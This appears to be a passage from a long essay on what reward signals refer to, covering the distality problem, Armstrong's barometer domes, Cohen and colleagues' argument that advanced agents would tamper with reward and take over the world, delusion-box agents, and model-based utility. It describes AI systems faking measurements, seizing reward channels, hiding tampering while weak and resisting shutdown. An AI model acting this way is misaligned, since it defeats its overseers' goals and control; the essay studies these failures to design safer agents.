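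A further difficulty is the disjunction problem. If the heat camera goes off for both people and bears, then when it does, "there is a person or a bear" is more probable than "there is a person". Under a theory on which a signal means its most probable content, the alarm would mean "person or bear", so a bear could never cause a false alarm.

Roche and Sober tested eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, plus 240 combinations of them. Some solve the distality problem and some solve the disjunction problem, but none solves both. The test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer under even one set of probabilities. They found another measure that passes, which compares the squares of two probabilities. But they call it "rather strange-looking" and show that it fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem.

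This is a problem for the view that correlation alone can make a reward refer to an outcome. If a reward stands for whatever it predicts well, it stands for the office, the image and the stored score all at once. If it stands for whatever it predicts best, it will usually stand for a link near the signal rather than the office. Designers can still use the tracking account to identify environments in which the signal and the outcome diverge, but the account doesn't establish which of them the reward refers to.

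### What a detector is for

Artiga and Sebastián think theories of representation need the notion of function. They give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that 60% of the bee-like insects a predator meets are droneflies, and that each insect is equally likely to trigger the same brain state, whichever species it is. Droneflies then cause the state more often than bees do. But the predator avoids these insects, which makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". If frequency determined meaning, killing some bees could change what the state meant.

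According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of a part of an organism is whatever natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected parts of that type to do. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a representation can be wrong when the system that produces it fails to perform its function.

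Function does not solve the distality problem on its own. Cells in a toad's brain respond to worms, and selection favoured the mechanism because toads that caught worms survived. But Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the mechanism works by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, so responding to those images is also one of its functions.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude the retina. Karen Neander would choose the more distant cause when the nearer one carries information about it but not the other way round. Schulte objects that this rule can pick out something inside the object instead of the object itself. If an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to catch red ones because they need potassium, then the toad's brain state might represent potassium. Schulte appeals instead to constancy mechanisms, which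 keep a perception stable while the input to the senses changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. The ball always accompanies the perception, whereas no single image does. Lance Balthazar argues that appealing to constancy mechanisms still fails to give distant and determinate contents, because of how light interacts with the visual system.

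Garson prefers an older proposal by Fred Dretske. A kangaroo rat can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to trigger the same internal state. Picking either the sight or the sound alone as what the state represents would be arbitrary, so the state represents the snake. Its meaning over time is not "the sight or the sound", or any other fixed list of signs, because the rat can learn new ones, such as a smell. Dretske conceded that if an organism has only one way to detect something, there is no principled way to say that its internal state represents the distant object rather than the nearby stimulus.

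People decide what artefacts are for, so the heat camera's function is to detect people, and the function of a cleaning robot's reward is to measure cleanliness. This answer is easy for designers, but it relies on their intentions, which philosophers who want to explain the mind in natural terms can't take for granted. We also can't infer from the reward's function what the trained robot pursues.

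A history of selection could also give a reward a function. Suppose engineers tried twenty reward functions and kept the one whose robots left the cleanest floors. That reward function is in use because it helped produce clean floors. But if every test floor was pale and all the dirt was dark, the engineers might equally have selected it for removing dark patches.

Dretske's concession applies to the cleaning robot, whose reward depends on one camera. By Dretske's standard, adding a dust sensor would bring the reward closer to referring to the room. But it would also make the reward easier to cheat, because each sign is sufficient by itself in his arrangement. The robot could get a full score by fooling either the camera or the dust sensor. The designers would be safer if they required both to agree instead.

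### Domes around the barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. People measure its success with barometers and reward it accordingly. The measurement channel runs from the atmosphere to the air beside each barometer, then to the reading, and finally to the reward. The AI can interfere at any of these points:

| What the AI does | Barometer readings | Air beside the barometers | Atmosphere as a whole | Wireheading? |
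|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Threatens the people who set the reward | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Sets the barometers to record high pressure | High | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Builds a small dome round each barometer and pumps in air | High | High | Almost unchanged | Yes |
| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | High | High | High | Not clearly |

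The domes are a physical version of the distality problem. The barometers inside correctly measure the air around them, but that air is no longer connected to the rest of the atmosphere.

Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the intended goal. This definition covers the first four cases. Because it mentions an intended goal, Armstrong says wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If people wanted only high readings, setting the barometers to record high pressure would be a success.

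The carbon dioxide case is different because the AI has changed something as large as the thing it was supposed to change, rather than just manipulating a measurement. The result would be a disaster, since the people presumably wanted pleasant weather, but Armstrong treats it as a failure of alignment without wireheading. A school that drills its pupils for an exam is another such case, because teachers teach facts and skills anyway.

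The definition depends on the word "narrow", which is vague. Suppose 10,000 barometers are spread evenly over the Earth, each under a dome. Domes with a radius of one metre would cover a negligible part of the surface. With a radius of 10 kilometres they would cover about 0.6% of it, and with 100 kilometres about 62%. Eventually the domes would merge into one dome round the planet, which Armstrong would not call wireheading. The barometers could show the same reading throughout, and there is no particular radius at which the domes stop being wireheading.

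One commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An AI that wanted high readings would build small ones, and an AI that wanted a high-pressure atmosphere would build a single big dome. That may be right about an ideal planner, but if a less than ideal system built medium-sized domes, we would still have to decide what to call them.

Whether a behaviour counts as wireheading also depends on the size of the surrounding world. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system learned to raise its score by circling and hitting the same targets without finishing the course. Armstrong is inclined not to call this wireheading, because hitting targets is a large part of the game. The term would better fit a similar loop in a city-building game, where the score is supposed to reflect taxes, population and much else.

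Armstrong also considers two other definitions of wireheading. The first, used in some papers with causal diagrams, is that the agent changes a measured value without changing the thing measured. Armstrong accepts this for the situations in the diagrams but thinks it misses others. The second is any divergence between the true goal and a substitute, which would include nearly every case in which optimising a proxy goes wrong.

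In the discussion below the post, Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed dropping the word "wireheading". Everitt uses "reward hacking" whenever the observed reward differs from the true reward. It is "reward gaming" if the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and "reward tampering" if the agent modifies that process. Everitt further divides tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. These terms are useful because they name the part that the agent interfered with and are suited to formal models. In Everitt's terms, Armstrong's wireheading is roughly "tampering with goal measurement".

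The domes are still hard to classify. The small ones count as tampering only if the air beside a barometer is part of the process that computes the reward. As the domes grow, that air becomes the atmosphere that the AI was supposed to change, so Everitt's terms also require us to draw a boundary somewhere.

Another commenter asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. One reason is that different exploits have different partial remedies. Locking the barometers' cases would stop the AI from changing their settings, but not from building domes. Measuring the pressure from aircraft too would expose small domes, but would not detect an atmosphere full of carbon dioxide. To rule that out, the designers would have to say more about the air they want.

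## A camera pointed at a number: whether experience can show what reward refers to

The designers of the barometer AI measured air pressure when they wanted pleasant air. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a problem would remain even if designers could measure exactly what they wanted. Michael Cohen explained the argument on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The argument uses a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience which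 actions bring high rewards.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- The box hypothesis: the reward is the number on the box.
- The camera hypothesis: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

Cohen calls the box and camera hypotheses the distal and proximal models, after the distality problem in philosophy. An agent that believed the box hypothesis would try to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation means improving the world. An agent that believed the camera hypothesis could hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

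Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure because it suggests that a more careful specification would have prevented it. Here the number is perfect, and the problem arises because a physical process has to deliver it. But the implemented reward function is still misspecified, because it takes an image as input and gives the card the same score as a box displaying 1.

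Cohen argues that an agent's program has to turn observations into actions, and he has seen no convincing way to make a written instruction such as "make the world better" play the intended part in that program. Language models now follow many written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which also have to reach the model through some physical process.

### One trial with a card

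Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | camera hypothesis) / P(evidence | box hypothesis)

Suppose the agent starts 10% confident in the camera hypothesis, so the odds are 1 to 9. On an ordinary day the box displays 0.6, the camera reads 0.6 and the reward is 0.6. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A million more ordinary days would not change them.

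Then the agent holds the card in front of the camera while the box still displays 0.6. The camera hypothesis predicts a reward of 1, and the box hypothesis predicts 0.6. To allow for faults in the equipment, suppose that under each hypothesis the predicted number has a probability of 99% and the other number 1%. The reward is 1, because the wiring does run through the camera. That result is 99 times as likely under the camera hypothesis, so the odds in its favor become 11 to 1, a probability of about 92%. After a second trial with the same result, they are 1,089 to 1.

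Would the agent bother to try? Say it plans 1,000 steps ahead, and honest work keeps the box at 0.6, for a total of 600 under either hypothesis. Trying the card costs one step of work, during which the box slips to 0.5. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent goes back to work and ends with 599.9. If the camera hypothesis is true, it can keep holding up the card and collect 1,000. Ignoring equipment faults, the expected total is

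0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 599.9 ≈ 639.9,

which beats 600. With these rewards and a plan of T steps, the trial is worth its cost whenever the odds on the camera hypothesis are better than 1 to 4T. For 1,000 steps that is 1 to 4,000, but for five steps it is only 1 to 20. Cohen gives the example of an agent that cares about just five rewards and thinks one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, and says it clearly shouldn't run the test. By the formula above, an agent with those odds would need to plan 250 million steps ahead.

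The calculation leaves out the risk that someone sees the card and switches the agent off. If that risk were more than about 6% per trial, the agent would do better to keep working. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a test that sacrifices less expected reward.

### Why no observation can refute the last hypothesis

The trial refutes the box hypothesis, but it doesn't prove the camera hypothesis. The agent could next alter the number in the wire behind the camera, and the reward would match the altered number. A test at any link counts against every hypothesis about links further from the agent. The last hypothesis in the chain is that the reward is whatever number arrives. No test can refute it, because every reward the agent observes is a number that arrived. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If we send a large reward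 to show that something about the world satisfies us, the agent may decide that sending the reward is what satisfied us.

One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested fixing this by having the designers hold up cards themselves during training and tell the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Because the correction is also a message, a hypothesis about messages can account for it.

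This is partly true by definition. If the agent's only task is to predict a signal, a hypothesis that identifies the reward with the signal can't fail. The designers, who treat the number as evidence about something else, would still call the card an error, and an agent could in principle treat the number the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents of this kind. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, and a "corruption function" determines how the two differ. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The shower reward may be corrupt, but if the robot leaves to bake cakes, the cake reward could equally be corrupt and the shower reward genuine.

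Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, no policy can guarantee good performance. For any world in which each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, there is another in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, and show that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

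Limiting the corruption does not always protect an agent that uses observed reward purely as evidence. Even if at most two of 100 risky states are corrupt, and the agent can move freely and stay in any state, there are sets of worlds in which it settles in a corrupt state for good. In the worst case, it loses 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

Information about a state does help when it comes from somewhere else. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of the two places corrupts its observations. If it learns about each place only while standing there, it can rule out only that the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. If it instead hears in both places, perhaps from a supervisor, that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, it can be certain of both values, because if either were wrong, both places would have to be corrupt.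 In general, the robot can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a place it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt, since the majority must then be right.

Observations can show an agent what its reward is meant to refer to if it already knows how far to trust its sources, but they can't supply that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues point out that without assumptions about how reliable its sources are, the agent couldn't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

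### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues go further than the card, and argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would seize control of its own reward. Cohen set out the six assumptions behind this on Hear This Idea:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each, and must work out quickly how to succeed in each one. Without this assumption, the camera hypothesis might never occur to the agent.
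2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Otherwise it might consider both hypotheses and never test them.
3. The agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. If it does, even a cheap test isn't worthwhile.
4. Testing is cheap. If every test costs too much, the agent will carry on with its ordinary work.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find some way to take over the world. If there is no such way, it has a motive to secure its reward but not the means.
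6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win. Otherwise people might stop it.

The word "world" in the fifth assumption applies even to an agent that only wants to hold up a card. People would take the card away and switch the agent off, so an agent that plans far ahead needs to make sure that they can't. Even then, a comet might hit the camera. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million is still an improvement by the agent's standard, and Cohen sees no obvious way to make the agent treat the effort as wasteful. The game in the sixth assumption is a contest for resources, in which the agent would use all available energy to protect its reward and people would want some of that energy to grow food. Cohen doesn't think that other advanced AI systems could guard against this. If they also care about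 their own rewards, the agent can offer to secure those too, and they would have no reason to refuse.

The argument also implies that a long-term planner too weak to win such a contest has good reason to avoid obvious tampering. Good behaviour from a weaker agent is therefore poor evidence that it believes the box hypothesis.

### Could the agent favour the box from the start?

The third assumption can be challenged because ordinary evidence doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. An agent that favored the box hypothesis strongly enough at the start would never try the card. Cohen agrees that this can happen. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves the Earth, a computer and a simulated chessboard, and the program would struggle to test the difference by moving pawns. But an agent that does useful work in the real world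 already has to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis would add little complexity to what it knows.

A common way to make "simple" precise is to give each hypothesis a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves its odds. Suppose the exception about the button makes the camera hypothesis 10 bits longer. Its odds fall from 1:9 to 1:9,216, and an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead no longer finds the card worth trying, though one that plans 10,000 steps ahead still does. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could use such complications to make an agent dismiss the camera hypothesis altogether.

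Accidental camera errors could also overcome a strong initial bias towards the box. If the agent has another way to find out what the box displays, each time the camera misreads a digit works like an unplanned trial with the card. If each misreading favours the camera hypothesis by 99 to 1, as before, five independent misreadings would overturn odds of a billion to one. The bias therefore lasts only as long as the camera is very reliable or the agent treats its errors as noise.

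### Does the agent aim at reward?

Another objection is that real systems may not plan towards reward at all. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward can shape a policy without becoming its aim. Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

Cohen made two replies on Hear This Idea. The first is that an agent that isn't trying to collect reward is unlikely to collect far more of it than any person could. In the second, he avoids the word "reward" and argues that an agent facing one new game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. Cohen treats the objection that a chess program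 just wants to win at chess as equivalent to saying that the program is convinced reward comes from winning.

The second reply is strong for agents that have to learn their goals as they work, but weaker for an agent that already has a settled aim and uses the score only to learn how to achieve it. Someone who wants to win a game fairly learns a lot from the score, but discovering that they could edit it wouldn't convince them that editing was the point of the game. An agent like that would learn something about the camera from the card trial, but its aim wouldn't change. The trial also works only if the agent still receives rewards, and many systems stop receiving them once training ends, though Cohen expects this to make those systems less useful for some tasks.

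The interviewers also raised the case of evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making most of us care about that above all. Cohen explained that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a situation like that and correct the policy in advance. That is a reason to expect stronger algorithms to leave fewer gaps between what a policy pursues and what earns reward, but a given system may still have some.

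### Remedies that break an assumption

Cohen recommends that researchers try to design agents for which at least one of the assumptions fails. The paper discusses five approaches and the main worries about each.

A myopic agent cares only about the next few rewards. Testing what reward refers to would therefore use up a larger share of the time it cares about, and taking over the world would take too long. Cohen is nervous about how far ahead such an agent could safely look, because an agent maximising its reward over the next hour might spend that hour arranging to break the clock that marks the hour's end. Cohen has also proposed sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and ending its task before the operator leaves. The agent could still manipulate the operator, but it would have no interest in what happened outside afterwards. It would be useful only for what the operator could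 understand and pass on.

*MONA* (2025) tests a myopic method in a small grid world that resembles the box and the camera. An agent gets 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can collect the reward more than once. If earning one reward without blocking the camera took 10 steps, the total would be 0.90. If earning two rewards by blocking it took 25 steps, the total would be 1.75. An agent that plans over the whole episode would therefore block the camera, even though doing so earns no immediate reward.

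**Risk aversion.** A pessimistic agent considers every reasonably plausible hypothesis and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. In the card example, honest work earns 600 under both hypotheses, while the trial might leave the agent with 599.9, so it keeps working as long as it considers the box hypothesis plausible. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it, and over time it learns to do at least as well as the mentor. It is hard to decide how pessimistic to make the agent, since one that avoids everything new will improve little on its mentor. The theoretical design is also highly idealised, although Cohen thinks that RAMBO, a practical algorithm by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, might lead to a safe version if scaled up.

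In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent receives no reward. It watches what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. Cohen finds the same ambiguity here. People's actions have good effects in the world, but they also reliably cause a record of human-like actions to appear in the agent's computer. If the agent took the record to be the goal, it would take control of the computer to keep such records appearing. Cohen allows that an agent might be more likely to dismiss from the start this hypothesis than the one about the camera.

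An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. Since no human has ever taken over the world, an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake. Cohen would most like developers to stop at imitation, but doubts that they all will, because they want systems that surpass people. Some people dispute that imitation is safe, and in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator could threaten humanity's survival and explain why they think the arguments are mistaken.

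**Quantilization.** A quantilizer falls between an imitator and a maximiser. It chooses at random from, say, the best 10% of the things a person might do, as measured by reward. Everitt and colleagues find that quantilizing may make an agent more robust to corrupt rewards if states with high reward greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Cohen worries that the agent only has a model of the person. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible model might give a one-in-a-million chance to an action the person would never take, because it can't rule the action out. If that action has the highest expected reward, a quantilizer that uses the best 10% will choose it once in 100,000 times, and one that uses the best trillionth will choose it every time.

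Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a similar weakness in a method that developers use to train language models. They start from a model that predicts human text, called the base policy, and train it with rewards while limiting how far it may move from where it started. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/β(a)],

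where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to an action a. If the new policy always does something to which the base policy gave probability p, the distance is −log p. A limit of 10 therefore allows it always to do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 times.

The paper proves that even a small limit may not restrain an agent whose base policy is an ideal Bayesian imitator. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave that way until some simple new event occurs, then pursue reward. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so the odds between them stay at the prior, as they did for the box and the camera. More human data doesn't rule out the longer hypothesis, and the agent can exploit that hypothesis when something new happens.

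The researchers trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it according to how positive a simulated student's replies were. The model learned to say almost nothing. The student also said nothing, and the scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. With a limit of 20, the model also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with this version. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data contained a teacher who behaved like this. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because staying silent was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

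They propose an imitator that gives an action no more probability than any of its plausible hypotheses does, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already proved that events that would be unlikely under the human demonstrator remain unlikely under this kind of imitator, and that its requests for help soon become rare. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, limiting the distance from this imitator is at least as strict as setting the same limit on the distance from the demonstrator. However, computing the imitator exactly is infeasible, and nobody knew how to approximate it well enough to test the proposal on a language model.

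## The delusion box: agents that value percepts and agents that value states of the world

The agent in Cohen's argument has to discover by experiment that its reward passes through a camera. Ring and Orseau (2011) skip that step in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. They ask which kinds of agent would use it.

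The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. It runs a program that converts each observation from the world into another, and the agent receives only the converted version. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as moving a mop, and also writes the program the box will run. The initial program passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent could replace it with one that always shows a spotless office and a reward of 1.

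### Four agents

Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised planners. Each starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis in a huge set of hypotheses about the world, rules out those that its experience contradicts, and chooses the action with the highest expected total utility. The agent values the futures it predicts using a utility function u(h), where the history h is the record of everything the agent has done and observed.

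| Agent | Utility at each step | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of the history | Not consistently |

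The reward-seeking agent is the simplest case. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it would get without using the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the reward is 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), or about 71% if r̄ is 0.6. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure the box exists.

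Giving an agent a goal in place of a reward doesn't prevent it from using the delusion box if the goal is still about what the agent sees. The goal-seeking agent's utility takes only observations as input, u(h) = g(o₁, …, oₜ), so the goal of a clean office has to be specified as a sequence of images. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose one image of a spotless office is enough and cleaning takes five steps. The box can deliver the image in one step, which is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, while cleaning is worth at most 2⁻⁵. The agent will therefore use the box if P is above 1/16.

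The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ. If worlds with a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/8, the agent will conclude that it is in one of them after about three errors. Learning to predict one detailed world with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 40 errors. The agent therefore learns about the box first and programs it to show the same observation forever, which makes all its later predictions correct.

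The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, prefers a history that its hypotheses made improbable, because such a history rules out many of those hypotheses. It learns nothing about the world outside the box from a picture it programmed itself, so it has a reason to look at the real office. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit general AI best. But the agent does not prefer a clean office to a dirty one, and would mop only if it expected to learn something.

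Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, giving proofs where they can. They also consider what happens if the world can overwrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the highest possible reward, so it only has to keep its program running. Ring and Orseau argue that, under reasonable conditions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

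### Judging the future by present standards

*Learning What to Value* proposes a different kind of agent. In it, Dewey (2011) objects that reinforcement learning produces agents that aim to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want. Dewey's observation-utility agent receives no reward. It has a utility function U over histories of actions and observations, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

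Σ P(history | action) × U(history),

where the sum covers every history that might follow.

Abram Demski explains the difference in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). A reward-seeking agent predicts what its scoring system will output in the future, while an observation-utility agent scores the predicted future with its current utility function. Suppose a cleaning robot could replace its scoring program with one that always returns 1. A reward-seeking robot predicts a stream of 1s and makes the change. An observation-utility robot runs its current program on the predicted images of a dirty office, gets a low score, and leaves the program alone.

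This removes the motive to change the scoring program but not the motive to use the delusion box. If U scores only the images, a predicted image of a spotless office gets the highest score even when the box produced it. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent applies its own utility function to predicted histories, as Dewey's agent does, and it still uses the box.

The history also contains the agent's actions, including the programs it wrote for the box, so a better U could ignore every image those programs produced. The designers would then need a similar rule for cloths, lens caps and anything else that keeps the image from showing the room. Dewey suggests giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and letting it learn from its observations which ones to weight most heavily.

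In Hibbard's (2011) *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. His judgement concerns the dogs in his mental model, which he built from past observations, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

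In symbols, the utility of a history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where q is the model that best explains the history, z is one possible sequence of hidden states in that model, and u_q is the value of that sequence. The image of a spotless office affects the result only through what it implies about the hidden states. If the model includes the delusion box, an image from the box implies nothing about the floor.

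### One decision, two agents

Suppose that 20% of an office floor is clean. Two robots have the same accurate model of the office and the same two options.

| Option | Clean floor in the image | Clean floor in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 80% | 80% |
| Use the delusion box | 100% | 20% |

The robots agree on every number in the table but compare different ones. The robot that values percepts uses the box because 100 is higher than 80, while the robot that values states of the world goes to work because 80 is higher than 20.

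The second robot's choice depends on its model. Suppose it finds a switch and knows only that the image turns spotless whenever the switch is on. The switch might control a delusion box, or it might start a powerful machine that really cleans the whole floor. If the robot assigns probability p to the machine, it expects the switch to leave 20 + 80p per cent of the floor clean. It will therefore press the switch instead of working if p is above 0.75, and it may be wrong about what the switch does. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that inaccurate models cause failures, including some much simpler than wireheading, such as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

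But the robot that values states has a reason to check what the switch does, for instance by running a mop over the floor, because the result could change its decision. The robot that values percepts has no such reason, because it gets a perfect image either way.

Hibbard demonstrates this motive in a small artificial world containing a true-or-false variable that the agent can observe directly. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its latest guess matches the variable's next value. By watching, it can be right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for an average of 0.875. If it sets its own observations, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

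Hibbard gives two examples of this kind but no general proof. The agent's motive to avoid deluding itself also depends on the world staying somewhat unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by deluding itself. This limitation matters less for a floor-cleaning robot, which needs to see what it is doing.

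In Hibbard's formulas, the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model, not to the matching variable in the world. Hibbard would ideally calculate utility from the actual state of the world but considers this impossible, because an agent has access to the world only through its observations. Designers who adopt this repair therefore have to ask which part of the model represents the office, and whether it does so correctly, rather than whether the reward signal represents a clean office.

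Hibbard has the designers specify that part before the agent starts learning. The specification might be a text description, a set of images or a mathematical definition, and the agent searches its finished model for something that matches. If the utility function were "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would need to find both John Smith and his health among the variables it had learned. A specification might match nothing or several things. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but leaves the method of matching to others.

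### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a website about AI alignment, explains why it is difficult for designers to use a reward to show the agent which part of its model they meant. In the article's example, the designers want the agent to put an apricot on a plate. This is an environmental goal because it concerns something in the agent's surroundings instead of its inputs. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on the plate.

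The button works as long as a real apricot is the only way to get it pressed. It stops working if the agent can easily make fake apricots, take control of the button, change the wiring behind it or control the reward channel directly. An agent that values states of the world could still learn the wrong goal from the button. During training, "there is an apricot on the plate", "the person believes there is one" and "the button is down" were always true together. All three are states of the world, so telling the agent to value a state doesn't specify which one.

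Arbital turns this into a test for training methods. The designers first limit the agent's actions so that it can earn the reward only with real apricots. They later relax the limits, which gives the agent easier ways to earn the reward. The method succeeds if the agent uses its new abilities to put apricots on plates more effectively. Freezing the agent's behaviour after the first phase doesn't count, because the agent has to improve at the task. The designers also can't rely on a sensor the agent can never fool, since a capable agent could put a television screen in front of any camera.

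One approach is to identify the hidden cause of the reward while the agent is too weak to interfere, then make the agent value that cause. Another is to give the agent a second signal that marks fake ways of getting the reward, expand its abilities several times, and then switch the signal off to see whether it has learned to avoid such methods in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the page, thought the second approach was closer to something researchers could try, but worried that it might only teach the agent to avoid its own interference. If somebody else tampered with the button, an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal would be more likely to keep putting out apricots.

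### Diamonds and a better physics

Suppose the designers avoid buttons and define the goal exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent with unlimited computing power that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem is to find diamond in the agent's ontology, the set of things that its model treats as existing. The designers might not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they might know and still be unable to locate carbon in the agent's model.

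The second difficulty arises with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its inputs from its actions. One of these programs might contain a perfect simulation of every atom, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in an arbitrary program. The designers can interpret only the program's predictions about the camera. If they design the agent to seek camera images of diamonds, it may hold pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

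The designers could instead allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, as physicists might have done before they knew about the nucleus. Carbon would always be an object of type 6, and the utility function would count type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. In our universe, it would soon observe experimental results that no simple world of classical atoms could produce. It has no hypotheses about nuclei or quantum fields, so its best explanation would be an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

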